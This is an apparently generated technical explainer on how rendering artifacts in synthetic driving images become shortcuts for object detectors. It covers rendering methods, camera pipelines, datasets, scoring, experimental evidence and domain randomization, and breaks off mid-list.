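# Rendering artifacts as shortcuts in detectors trained on synthetic driving data

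## How synthetic driving images are made and what a shortcut is

In computer vision, synthetic data are automatically labeled images made by a renderer or a generative model instead of a camera. Developers of driver assistance and self-driving systems use them to train detectors, the programs that find cars and pedestrians in a camera image and draw a box around each. The main appeal is that the labels are automatic. A detector needs thousands of training images with the objects already marked, and people have to mark the camera images. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports that finely outlining one street scene took more than an hour and a half. A renderer already has the position of every car it draws, so it can produce the labels itself.

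Rendered images also differ from photographs in ways that nobody intended. A rendering artifact is an image property that comes from how software rendered the image and that camera images lack or show differently, such as an outline that is too crisp, a wall whose bricks repeat every two metres, or a grey sky with no grain. A detector can come to depend on these artifacts because training reinforces any cue that lowers the error, and it may then do badly on real roads. Researchers disagree about how much this harms performance and how to fix it, and much of the disagreement is about details of how rendered and camera images are made.

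### One frame through a game engine

In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) built several much-used training sets from the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V). The game generates each frame from a description of a scene, which consists of 3D models, usually meshes of triangles; materials and textures, which are flat images wrapped around the models to make them look like paint, brick or asphalt; light sources; and a virtual camera. Game artists make most of this by hand and reuse it freely.

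The graphics card turns the description into pixels by rasterization. It projects each triangle onto the pixel grid and works out which pixels the triangle covers. If two surfaces cover the same pixel, the card draws the nearer one. A small program then computes the pixel's colour from the texture, the material and the direction of the lights. The card has to do this many times a second, which leaves no time to follow light as it bounces around a street. Game engines therefore depend on lighting computed in advance and on heavy approximation (Tsirikoglou, Kronander and colleagues, 2017, *Procedural Modeling and Physically Based Rendering for Synthetic Data Generation*). In the simplest form of rasterization, a pixel on the edge of a car belongs wholly to the car or wholly to the background. This produces a hard, stair-stepped outline, which engines soften to varying degrees.

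The labels come from the same rendering process as the images. Besides the colour image, the graphics card keeps a depth buffer, which stores the distance to the surface at each pixel, and a stencil buffer, which in GTA V stores a number for the kind of object there. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues copied both and wrote a program that turns them into boxes automatically. The game already has a rough box for each car near the player, but it is too loose for training, so the program traces the outline of the car pixels in the stencil buffer. Where one car partly hides another, the two share an outline. The program separates them by computing the mean depth inside the outline, keeping only the pixels close to that mean, and fitting a new box around what remains. Finally, it adds boxes for car pixels that still have none, which typically belong to distant cars that the game draws but no longer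 tracks as physical objects.

### Other ways to make the frame

Path tracing replaces the approximations of rasterization with a simulation of light. Its basis is the rendering equation, which gives the light that leaves a point on a surface in a particular direction:

outgoing light = emitted light + ∫ (incoming light × reflectance × cos θ) dω

The integral runs over all directions ω from which light can arrive. θ is the angle between that direction and the perpendicular to the surface, and the reflectance describes how much of the arriving light the material reflects in the direction of interest. The light arriving at one point is the light leaving other points, so the unknown quantity appears on both sides of the equation. A path tracer estimates the solution by sampling many random paths from each pixel into the scene, adding up the light they collect at each bounce, and averaging. At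 the edge of a car, some paths hit the car and others hit the road behind it, so the average is a soft transition. A camera sensor produces much the same transition because its pixels also gather light over a small area. Spreading the paths over a short interval of time similarly produces motion blur. Path tracing takes a lot of computing time, which is why it developed in film production.

Procedural scene generation determines what is in the scene, and it works with either way of drawing. A game has one hand-built city, so the more frames are taken from it, the more they resemble each other. A procedural generator instead builds scenes from rules and random draws. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method, a scene grammar, which lays out the centreline of the road, adds parallel lanes, puts cars on each lane, and draws their positions and other attributes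 from probability distributions that someone has to tune. Tsirikoglou and colleagues generate a new world for every image, down to the cracks in the road, the height of the kerb and the cloud cover. However, their cars and pedestrians come from a small library of models, so position, orientation and some of the surface vary between images while the shapes stay the same.

Neural reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. Software fits a 3D model to the recorded images until views rendered from the model match them, then renders the street from new positions, such as one lane further left. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), the model is a neural network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space and viewing direction. In Gaussian splatting, it is a cloud of soft coloured blobs, often millions, that a graphics card can project onto the image very quickly. The colours come from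 photographs rather than artist-painted textures, so they include the effects of the original camera's processing and the light during the recording. The faults are also different, typically smears and floating fragments in places that the car's cameras never captured clearly.

### One frame through a camera

When a camera photographs a real street, its lens blurs the image slightly and lets less light reach the corners than the centre. It also bends each wavelength by a different amount, which leaves thin coloured fringes along edges between dark and bright regions (chromatic aberration).

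A camera has a grid of photodiodes behind its lens, each of which turns photons into electric charge. The readings are noisy because photons arrive at random and the electronics add further fluctuations. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard model, in which the variance of the noise is A + B × u, where u is the pixel's noise-free brightness and A and B are constants. For example, if A = 1 and B = 2, a pixel of brightness 50 has a variance of 101 and so a typical error of about 10, while a pixel of brightness 200 has a typical error of about 20. At this stage, the error in each pixel is independent of the errors around it.

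A photodiode cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the grid and each pixel records only one of the three. The camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which is called demosaicing. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) remark in *Mobile Computational Photography* that two thirds of the finished image is in this sense made up. Because neighbouring pixels now share measurements, they also share errors, and the grain becomes correlated.

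A processor then turns the sensor data into the final image. White balance multiplies each colour channel by a constant so that grey things look grey, which also amplifies the noise by a different factor in each channel. A tone curve compresses the sensor's 10 to 14 bits into the output's 8 to 10 bits. Denoising removes grain and, if set too strong, fine detail. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into frequency coefficients and rounds them, which removes much of the faintest detail. Manufacturers keep many of these algorithms secret and tune them to taste, so two cameras can produce visibly different pictures of the same street.

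Driving cameras follow this outline with variations, so real training images also carry marks from processing. Cordts and colleagues recorded Cityscapes through a windshield, using automotive sensors that deliver 16 bits per colour. They then demosaiced the frames, corrected their geometry and compressed them to 8 bits with a logarithmic curve. They set the curve separately for each image, which they acknowledge made the images less realistic but easier to annotate.

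A game's rasterizer computes all three colours at every pixel, exactly and without noise, whereas a camera measures one of them imprecisely and interpolates the other two. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) observe in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* that rendering engines generally do not model noise, blur and chromatic aberration realistically. Adding such effects to a rendered image is called sensor simulation.

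### The datasets

A few datasets recur in this research. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues built Sim 10k and Sim 200k from GTA V frames and found that a detector trained on enough of them outscored one trained on Cityscapes when both were tested on a third dataset, KITTI. Virtual KITTI recreates five KITTI drives in the Unity game engine. According to Naver Labs Europe, each drive comes in several versions, with the camera turned or the weather and time of day changed. A more photorealistic second edition followed in 2020. SYNTHIA is a virtual city, also built in Unity. *Synscapes* (Wrenninge and Unger, 2018) used path tracing to render 25,000 procedurally generated street scenes, then added simulated lens scatter and sensor noise. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that each research group uses to render its own images.

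Among the datasets of real images, KITTI comes from Karlsruhe and Cityscapes from 50 cities, most of them German. Cityscapes deliberately excludes heavy rain and snow. For *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected videos from tens of thousands of American drivers and labelled one frame of each video. About half of the videos were shot at night. nuImages comes from test vehicles in Boston and Singapore.

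| Dataset | Year | Renderer or camera | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim 10k | 2016 | GTA V game engine | 10,000 |
| Sim 200k | 2016 | GTA V game engine | 200,000 |
| Virtual KITTI | 2016 | Unity game engine | over 21,000 |
| SYNTHIA | 2016 | Unity game engine | over 13,000 |
| Synscapes | 2018 | Path tracer | 25,000 |
| CARLA renders | Simulator since 2017 | Unreal game engine | Differs by study |
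| KITTI | 2012 | Car-mounted camera | 7,481 |
| Cityscapes | 2016 | Car-mounted camera | 5,000 fine, 20,000 coarse |
| BDD100K | 2018 | Drivers' own cameras | 100,000 |
| nuImages | 2020 | Car-mounted cameras | about 93,000 |

The KITTI figure counts only its training images, whose labels are public. Of the 5,000 finely annotated Cityscapes images, 2,975 are for training, and most comparisons use that smaller number.

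### What a detector does and how to score it

A detector starts with a backbone, a neural network that turns pixels into features. These features form a coarse grid of numbers in which each cell summarises the patch of image around it. Developers rarely train the backbone from scratch. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues, for instance, began with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so even their "synthetic only" detector had been partly trained on real images.

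Detectors turn image features into boxes in several ways. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its edges. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Faster R-CNN dominates research on how detectors perform on unfamiliar kinds of image. The faster YOLO family skips the proposals and predicts boxes directly from the feature grid. DETR uses a fixed set of learned queries, each of which gathers information from the whole grid and returns either one box or "no object". All three produce a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score.

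Evaluators decide whether a box is correct by computing its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. The IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but as an error at 0.7, the usual threshold for cars in KITTI.

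Average precision (AP) then summarizes the whole list. Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, and one car is missed. AP uses the precision at each correct box, meaning the share of boxes up to that point that are right, which here is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. Each correct box accounts for a quarter of the cars, and the missed car contributes nothing, so AP = ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.69. If the second box is the one with an IoU of 0.67, raising the threshold to 0.7 makes it an error. Only the first and fourth boxes remain correct, with precisions of 1/1 and 2/4, and AP drops to 0.38 even though the detector is the same. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only at the same threshold, and benchmarks also differ in how they smooth the precision values.

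Some papers average AP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and mean average precision (mAP) usually means AP averaged over object classes. KITTI adds three levels of difficulty. An easy car is fully visible and at least 40 pixels high, with no more than 15% of it outside the image. The moderate and hard levels include cars as small as 25 pixels high and allow more of the car to be hidden or cut off.

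### Shortcuts and gaps

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not once the detector is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position, and each of these rules gives the right answer on any new picture made the same way. The network learned to use position, and it did no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

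If a developer trains a detector on GTA V frames and holds back a tenth of them for testing, the test frames will have the same outlines, textures and lack of noise as the training frames. The detector could score high whether it recognises cars or the way the game draws them. The developer needs images from another source to find out which it has learned.

The synthetic-to-real gap is the loss of accuracy on real images when a detector trains on synthetic instead of comparable real images. Hofmeijer and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any drop in performance when a detector trained on synthetic images is tested on real ones. The comparison with real training images matters because a detector trained on photographs from one city and one camera can also lose accuracy in another city. If a detector trained on rendered frames reaches an AP of 0.50 on KITTI and one trained on Cityscapes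 reaches 0.60, the gap is 0.10. The gap would probably be larger if the second detector were trained on KITTI itself, so a figure for the gap means little unless the real training set is known.

Kar and colleagues divide the gap into an appearance gap and a content gap. The appearance gap comes from differences in how things are rendered, such as light, surfaces, noise and colour. The content gap comes from differences in what is in the scene and where. Virtual KITTI, for example, matches the positions and poses of its cars to recordings from Karlsruhe, which keeps the content gap small for tests on KITTI. But a detector meant for Tokyo would need training images with heavier traffic and taller buildings, no matter how well the software rendered them.

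The appearance gap and the content gap are not sharply separated. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts the detail of 3D models as appearance, while Kar and colleagues count the types of object in a scene as content. By these definitions, a car with too few polygons would be an appearance problem and a city with only ten car models would be a content problem, although both come from the same limited library of 3D models. Rendering artifacts are part of the appearance gap, so only removing them does not reduce the content gap.

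## How a detector comes to rely on a rendering artifact

The harm a rendering artifact does depends on where in the image it appears. If it appears on the labelled cars but not on the background, it predicts the label, and the detector can learn to find the artifact instead of the car. If it covers the whole image, it does not show where the cars are, but the detector still learns its features from images that all have the artifact, and those features may work badly on photographs.

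### What the artifacts look like in pixels

Hard outlines are easy to see in the pixel values. Suppose a dark car with a brightness of 40 is in front of a road with a brightness of 160. Along a row of pixels that crosses the edge of the car, a simple rasterizer produces 160, 160, 40, 40, while a camera might produce 160, 140, 80, 45, 40. Graphics programmers call the rasterizer's stair-stepped edges aliasing.

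Seams appear when a developer cuts an object out of one image and pastes it into another, or renders a car on top of a photograph. Cut-outs are rarely exact and may include a thin rim of the old background or miss a slice of the object. Even with a perfect cut, the object may be sharper or brighter than its new surroundings, or have a different tint, and the difference begins abruptly at the border.

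Rendered surfaces also lack sensor noise. Evenly lit, plain car paint can have exactly the same value in every pixel, while in a photograph the values vary. Developers often add noise to fix this, but the simplest kind is still an artifact, though a subtler one, because it has the same strength everywhere and is independent from one pixel to the next, unlike the noise in a finished camera image.

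In a game, one photographed patch of asphalt may cover a whole street, so the same crack repeats at regular intervals. 3D models are also reused, so a training set made with a library of ten car models can contain a hundred thousand cars but only ten headlight designs.

An engine's simplified lighting is visible in its shadows and reflections. A real shadow is sharp near the object that casts it and softer further away, and the gap under a parked car is darker than the road around it. An engine may draw every shadow equally sharp or fail to darken the gap under the car. A real car's paint and windows reflect the street around it, but an engine may make every car reflect the same stored image of a generic sky.

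### Object-tied and image-wide artifacts

An object-tied artifact appears on the labelled objects but not on their background, while an image-wide artifact appears everywhere. The same flaw can be either, depending on how the developer made the image. A frame from GTA V has no sensor noise anywhere, so missing noise does not help a detector tell cars from road. But if the developer renders a car onto a KITTI photograph, the car is the only part of the image without noise, which can help the detector find it. Rozantsev, Lepetit and Fua (2014), in *On Rendering Synthetic Images for Training an Object Detector*, drew 3D models of drones onto photographs and added noise only to the drone's pixels, since the backgrounds already had some.

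A hard outline is weak evidence of a car in a game frame, because lamp posts, kerbs and buildings have hard outlines too. It is stronger evidence in a composite of rendered cars and a photographed street, where only the cars have them.

Repeated car models are tied to the objects in either case, but they cause a different problem. A headlight is a legitimate sign of a car both in the game and on real roads, but a detector that has memorised the game's car designs may miss cars with other designs.

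Image-wide artifacts affect what the network learns to measure. Suppose a network detects edges by subtracting neighbouring pixels. In a noiseless rendered image, an edge between brightness 100 and brightness 160 gives a difference of 60 and flat areas give 0, so subtraction finds every edge. A camera might spread the same edge over three steps of 20 and add noise with a typical error of 10 to each pixel. The difference at the edge then drops to about 20, while noise alone produces typical differences of 14 in flat areas (√(10² + 10²)), so subtraction no longer reliably separates edges from noise. Unlike training on photographs, training only on clean renders doesn't favour features that average over more pixels.

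### A worked example with two cues

A small calculation shows how much an artifact tied to objects can harm a detector. Suppose a detector judges image patches by two cues, car shape and a hard outline. Car shape appears on 90% of car patches and 10% of background patches, in both rendered and real images. A hard outline appears on 99% of car patches and 1% of background patches in rendered images, but on 10% of both in real images. Assume that car and background patches are equally common and that the cues are independent within each class.

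A detector that weighs the evidence correctly for its rendered training images follows Bayes' rule:

odds of a car = prior odds × factor for shape × factor for outline

The prior odds are 1. Finding the shape multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.10 = 9, and not finding it divides them by 9. A hard outline changes the odds in the same way, but by a factor of 0.99/0.01 = 99.

Now the detector sees a real car with the right shape and no hard outline. The odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. A detector that ignored outlines would have given the same car 90%. Most real cars are like this one:

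| Shape | Hard outline | Probability the detector gives | Share of real cars | Share of real background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99.9% | 9% | 1% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 81% | 9% |
| No | Yes | 92% | 1% | 9% |
| No | No | 0.1% | 9% | 81% |

If the detector reports a car whenever the probability exceeds 50%, it reports exactly the patches with a hard outline. In real images, 10% of cars and 10% of background patches have one, so the detector does no better than guessing there. On new rendered images, it classifies 99% of patches correctly, compared with 90% for a detector that uses only shape. A developer who tested both detectors on held-out rendered images would therefore choose the one that fails on real images.

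Suppose the developer in this example softens the outlines of half the rendered cars. About half of them now lack a hard outline, so its absence hardly counts against a car, and the real car from before gets a probability of about 82%. But a hard outline still counts strongly in favour of a car, because the rendered background still has almost none. The detector would therefore keep raising false alarms on hard-edged pieces of real background. To stop these, the developer would also have to add hard outlines to the rendered background. If they were equally common on rendered cars and rendered background, they would carry no information, and the detector would rely only on shape.

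Real cues depend on one another and vary in degree, and a neural network doesn't have to weigh them by Bayes' rule. There is good reason to think it often gives an easy cue even more weight than the rule would.

### Why networks favour easily extracted cues

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from its input. They built artificial datasets with a core cue that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was at most equally reliable. They then made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, so that it caused larger changes in the input, and compared how much a trained network relied on the shortcut with how much an optimal classifier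 would.

The networks preferred the amplified cue when both cues were equally reliable and, with enough amplification, even when it was less reliable. Linear models showed hardly any bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, with some approximations. Every modern detector is deep and nonlinear, so this bias probably affects all of them to some degree.

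The bias also appeared in a test with simple pictures, each containing a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. As the circle grew relative to the square, an image network called ResNet-18 depended more on the circle, even when its colour was the less reliable cue.

Hermann and colleagues did not test rendering artifacts, so applying their findings here requires some inference. A hard outline involves large jumps in brightness but covers few pixels. For a car 100 pixels wide and 50 high, a one-pixel outline around the box would cover about 300 of 5,000 pixels, or 6%. Missing noise is a tiny difference spread over the whole car. An early layer of the network can pick up both by comparing neighbouring pixels. To recognise the shape of a car, the network has to combine edges, wheels and windows across the whole patch, and that combination changes with the viewpoint. Earlier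 experiments that Hermann and colleagues review also suggest that a network would favour the artifacts, since networks relied more on cues with a simple linear relation to the label than on cues that required nonlinear processing.

Once a network has learned an easy cue, it also learns harder ones more slowly. Detectors commonly learn to classify by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of error. The correction from each training example is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the right answer. At the start of training, the network might give a rendered car a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.5. After it has learned to use the outline, it might give 99%, a difference of 0.01. The correction from a typical car is then one-fiftieth as large, so the network learns little from it about the car's shape.

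### Evidence on seams and outlines

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, measured the effect of seams almost in isolation, although with kitchens rather than roads. They cut packaged household products out of photographs, pasted them onto photographs of indoor scenes, and used the results to train a Faster R-CNN detector. Both the objects and the backgrounds came from cameras, so they already had real noise and real texture. The researchers then varied how they blended the object into the background and tested each detector on real photographs of kitchens, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

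| Pasted training images | mAP |
|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
| Mixed kinds of blending | 72.4 |
| Same scene repeated with different kinds of blending | 73.7 |
| As above, plus unlabelled distractor objects | 76.2 |

Repeating each scene with different blending raised the mAP by almost 8 points over no blending. This matches the two-cue example, because when the object stays the same and the seam changes, no particular seam reliably predicts the label. Distractors, which are pasted objects without labels, put seams on the background too. They added another 2.5 points, although some of that may have come from the more cluttered scenes.

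Poisson blending alone gave worse results than no blending. For a packet of rice, AP fell from 57.7 without blending to 20.7 with it. Poisson blending smooths the border, but it also changes the object's lighting, and *DeePaste* (2021), which reuses the same experimental setup, reports that it often hides large parts of the object.

Dwibedi and colleagues found that preventing pasted objects from overlapping lowered mAP from 73.7 to 63.1, a bigger loss than they saw from leaving the seams unblended. Partly hidden objects are a matter of scene content, and a detector trained without them does badly however clean the outlines are. A detector trained on real kitchen images reached 86.3, still about 10 points higher than one trained on pasted images with all the improvements.

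In *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning*, Lepetit, Hinterstoisser and colleagues (2017) used 3D models, which is closer to the case of rendered cars. They rendered ten household objects, industrial parts and toys with very simple lighting and placed them on cluttered photographs. They added noise to the object, then blurred it together with the adjacent background pixels. They also trained detectors with individual steps left out. Blurring gave what they called "a huge performance boost". Adding noise or varying the colour of the light helped only a little, by an amount that depended on which of their two cameras took the test images.

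They ran these comparisons with a frozen backbone, whose weights stayed fixed after training on real photographs. The later layers could still learn from the rendered images, so the size of the blurring effect suggests that features learned from photographs are not enough to stop a detector from relying on hard outlines. However, the blur covered the inside of the object as well as its border, so some of the gain may have come from matching the general softness of a camera image rather than from removing the outline.

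The small effect of noise is also ambiguous. The researchers applied the blur last, which would have smoothed away much of the noise, so they may have tested a weak version of the remedy.

Lepetit and colleagues also tried the mixed blending from *Cut, Paste and Learn* and found no significant improvement. The two papers' results are compatible if a single well-chosen blur had already removed most of the cue. Still, they show that mixing blending methods does not reliably help across setups.

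The amount of blur matters too. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) describes tests with rendered vehicles in overhead images. The researchers subtracted the empty background from the image with vehicles, blurred the difference, and added it back, which softened the vehicles and left the background sharp. A blur level σ of 2.4 worked best on real images. Less blur left the vehicles too crisp, and much more made them almost vanish. This value would not carry over to a dashboard camera, because a car seen from a great height covers far fewer pixels than one seen through a windscreen.

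### Why the same artifact affects detectors differently

Rozantsev and colleagues trained three kinds of detector on a mix of real and synthetic images of drones, and tested them on real images. The synthetic images included four effects tuned to match real examples: blurred object boundaries, motion blur, sensor noise and adjusted surface reflection. To test each effect, the researchers removed it and tuned the other three again.

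| | DPM | AdaBoost | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| With synthetic images, all effects | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Without boundary blur | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Without motion blur | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Without noise | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Without surface adjustment | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The scores are average precision. DPM (deformable part model) and AdaBoost are older methods that use hand-designed measurements of brightness gradients, while the CNN is a neural network that learns its own features. For DPM, omitting any one effect cancelled the whole benefit of the synthetic images. For AdaBoost, omitting motion blur or noise made the synthetic images harmful. The CNN lost at most one point when blur or noise was omitted, and four when surface adjustment was omitted.

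DPM and AdaBoost are probably so sensitive to sharp edges and noise because both directly change the gradients these detectors measure. The CNN is the closest of the three to a modern detector. Its performance dropped only slightly without noise, which agrees with the result of Lepetit and colleagues, but it also dropped only slightly without boundary blur, which does not. The difference may be due to the real images in the CNN's training data, which contain drones with natural outlines. Lepetit and colleagues trained without real images of their objects.

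Rozantsev and colleagues also found that visual similarity is a poor guide to which artifacts matter. DPM scored 0.78 when they tuned the effects to match real images pixel by pixel, which was below its score with no synthetic images, but 0.93 when they matched the gradient measurements that DPM uses. A developer who removes the flaws that look worst to people may therefore leave the ones the detector depends on.

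### Camera effects and reflections in driving scenes

*Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision* (2017) describes a test of this kind on driving scenes. The researchers used a path tracer to render cars into 200 street photographs, making 20 versions of each with up to five rendered cars per version. They imitated several camera effects on the rendered cars by shifting colours to mimic chromatic aberration, adding blur that depended on distance, and adjusting colour and contrast. Most of their detailed comparisons used instance segmentation, in which a network marks the exact pixels of each car rather than drawing a box.

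Imitating the camera effects clearly mattered for accuracy on real images, but accurate reflections made little difference. The network performed about equally well whether the rendered cars reflected their actual surroundings, a different place along the same drive, or nothing.

This is what one would expect if the object-tied artifacts caused most of the harm. The photographs already had blur and colour fringes, so an untreated car would have been the only object without them. A wrong reflection is also tied to the car, but it is a much harder cue to extract because the network would have to compare the bodywork with the street to detect it. The experiment does not show which camera effect was responsible, because the researchers added them all at once.

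They also varied the background behind the same mixture of real and rendered cars. With a plain black background, the network learned to depend on the blackness and did poorly on real images. Random Flickr photographs helped, Virtual KITTI streets helped more, and real streets worked best. The researchers attribute the gap between Virtual KITTI streets and real ones to the difference in appearance between the cars and their background.

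These results are less certain to apply to frames rendered entirely by a game engine, such as those in Sim 10k. In those frames, the car and the street share most artifacts, so a hard outline or missing grain should predict the label less well than in a composite. The image-wide effects remain, but the experiments with pasted objects provide little evidence about them.

### Controlled tests with texture, light and background

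*A New Benchmark* (Tang and Jia, 2023) provides some evidence on artifacts that do not predict the label, although it studies image classification rather than detection and does not use driving scenes. Tang and Jia rendered objects from ten classes with random textures, lights, viewpoints and photographic backgrounds, and trained networks to name the object. With all these factors randomized, a network trained from scratch on 120,000 images classified 87.6% of new rendered images correctly. They then fixed one factor at a time in the training images and left the test images varied.

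Accuracy fell to 79.6% when every training object was metal and to 50.3% when every object was plastic. The material was the same for all ten classes, so the networks could not have used it as a shortcut to the class. They had never had to recognise the objects in other materials. An image-wide artifact can do harm in the same way, and so, plausibly, could a training set with few textures. Fixing the position of the light lowered accuracy by only about one point, in line with the small effect of reflections in the street scenes. Fixing the camera position lowered it far more, to between 24.6% and 33.8%.

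Tang and Jia also tested whether the networks used the background as a shortcut. They trained on a continuous supply of new images, with strong random cropping and colour changes, and then removed the backgrounds from the test images. Accuracy was 96.5% without backgrounds and 96.3% with them, and they conclude that the networks did not depend on context. The result is convincing, but it follows largely from how they built the data. They chose each background at random, so it carried no information about the object.

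The same network classified only 42.8% of real photographs correctly, so removing the background shortcut did not recover most of the accuracy lost on real images. The test does not show how much of the remaining loss came from rendering artifacts, because the rendered training and test images came from the same renderer and shared its flaws, and real photographs also contain other shapes, poses and settings.

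### Artifacts in AI-edited images

Generative models leave artifacts of their own. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used the image-editing models Flux and Qwen to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles, so that they could train a detector to recognise camouflaged vehicles without collecting real pictures of them. Most of the images are close-ups taken from the ground, so they resemble neither aerial views nor ordinary traffic.

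A detector trained on the 360 original photographs scored an mAP of 86.6 on real vehicles without camouflage, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector trained only on Flux edits scored 28.4 on the same test. On camouflaged vehicles, which the edits should have helped with, the Flux detector scored 30.0, against 56.8 for the detector trained on the originals. The absence of the original photographs from training cannot by itself explain the low scores, because a detector trained only on Qwen edits scored 72.4 on the vehicles without camouflage, and one trained only on photographs with black bars drawn over them scored 77.0.

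Stein and colleagues attribute the collapse to generation artifacts that the detector had learned and that real images lack. They noticed that Flux tended to draw the camouflage more sharply than the surrounding photograph, which would make sharpness an artifact tied to the object. But blurring the edited images to remove this difference raised the score on camouflaged vehicles only from 30.0 to 31.4. A second pass through a generative model, meant to even out noise, texture and colour, brought it to 34.0. Neither treatment helped consistently across mixtures of real and edited images. They conclude that these differences were not the main reason Flux did worse than Qwen.

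The artifact explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. Sharp camouflage could help a detector locate a vehicle but not identify which of the 15 types it was, which was the hard part of the test. Stein and colleagues also observed that Qwen preserved the vehicles' geometry better than Flux did. If Flux changed the barrels and turrets that distinguish the types, the detector would have learned the wrong shapes, and blurring would not fix that. Removing the roughly 10% of images with obvious faults did not help either, although subtler distortions could have remained.

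Including real photographs in the training data prevented most of the damage. On vehicles without camouflage, the detector scored 75.9 when one quarter of the training images were real and the rest were Flux edits. It scored 87.3 when three quarters were real, about the same as with real images alone.

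## The case for randomizing the rendered scene

Domain randomization means varying textures, lights, poses and backgrounds so widely that a detector cannot rely on any single rendering style. Developers use it instead of finding and removing artifacts one at a time, and they accept unrealistic training images, such as a car covered in a holiday photo and floating over a beach.

### The argument

The usual argument for randomizing the rendered scene comes from Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017). They wrote in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that with enough variability in the simulator, "the real world may appear to the model as ...".

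The two-cue example shows why this could work. Suppose the developer gives hard outlines to half of the rendered cars and half of the background patches. The factors for hard and soft outlines both become 0.50/0.50 = 1. A real car with the right shape and no hard outline then gets a probability of 90% instead of 8%.

The share of patches with a hard outline should be the same for cars and background, but its size doesn't matter. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can rely on an easy cue over a more reliable one, so reducing the difference between the two shares without eliminating it may still leave a harmful shortcut.

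Image-wide artifacts never predicted the label, so the argument for randomizing them is different. Suppose every rendered street has a contrast of 100 on some scale, while real cameras produce anything from 80 to 130. A detector trained only on rendered streets has seen no images with a contrast of 130. If the developer draws the contrast uniformly between 50 and 150, the training range covers every camera, even though half of the training images have a contrast that no camera produces.

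A real image has to fall inside the randomized range for every property that matters. If there were ten independent properties and 95% of real images fell inside the range for each, only about 60% would fall inside all ten ranges (0.95¹⁰). Developers also have to know which properties to vary. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate what a detector will meet in use, so even very wide variation is not guaranteed to cover real conditions.

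### First tests on a tabletop

Tobin and colleagues worked on robots rather than cars. They trained a network to locate a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table so that a robot arm could pick it up. Every surface in each scene got a random colour, colour gradient or checked pattern. The lights, the camera position and up to ten distracting objects also varied. Since the colours were random, the network could recognise an object only by its size and shape.

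The network located objects in 480 webcam images with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulated images. Real images were therefore not quite equivalent to another variation of the simulated scene, but the estimates were accurate enough for the robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

As the argument predicts, accuracy depended on the number of textures. With 10,000 training images, accuracy got much worse when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures and lights. With 1,000 sets of textures, 1,000 images did about as well as 10,000, which suggests that varied surfaces mattered more than varied positions. Leaving distractors out of the training images raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Random noise made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

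The researchers had expected to need a network pretrained on photographs, but a network trained from scratch did nearly as well when given enough rendered images. This supports randomization more strongly than most later work does, because the network learned its features without any real images. However, the task was easier than driving, since each network looked for one object of known size and shape, always on the same table.

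### How to make a randomized car image

Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, applied the method to cars. Their program makes each image as follows:

1. It picks a random number of cars, at most 14, from 36 downloaded 3D models of ordinary saloons and hatchbacks, and puts them at random positions and angles. There is no street to keep them on.
2. It adds a random number of unlabelled objects, which the researchers call flying distractors. These include cones, spheres, arrows, trees and pedestrians.
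3. It wraps a random picture from Flickr 8K, a collection of about 8,000 photographs, around each car. The distractors get random textures too.
4. It puts between 1 and 12 point lights at random places and adds one broad light for general illumination.
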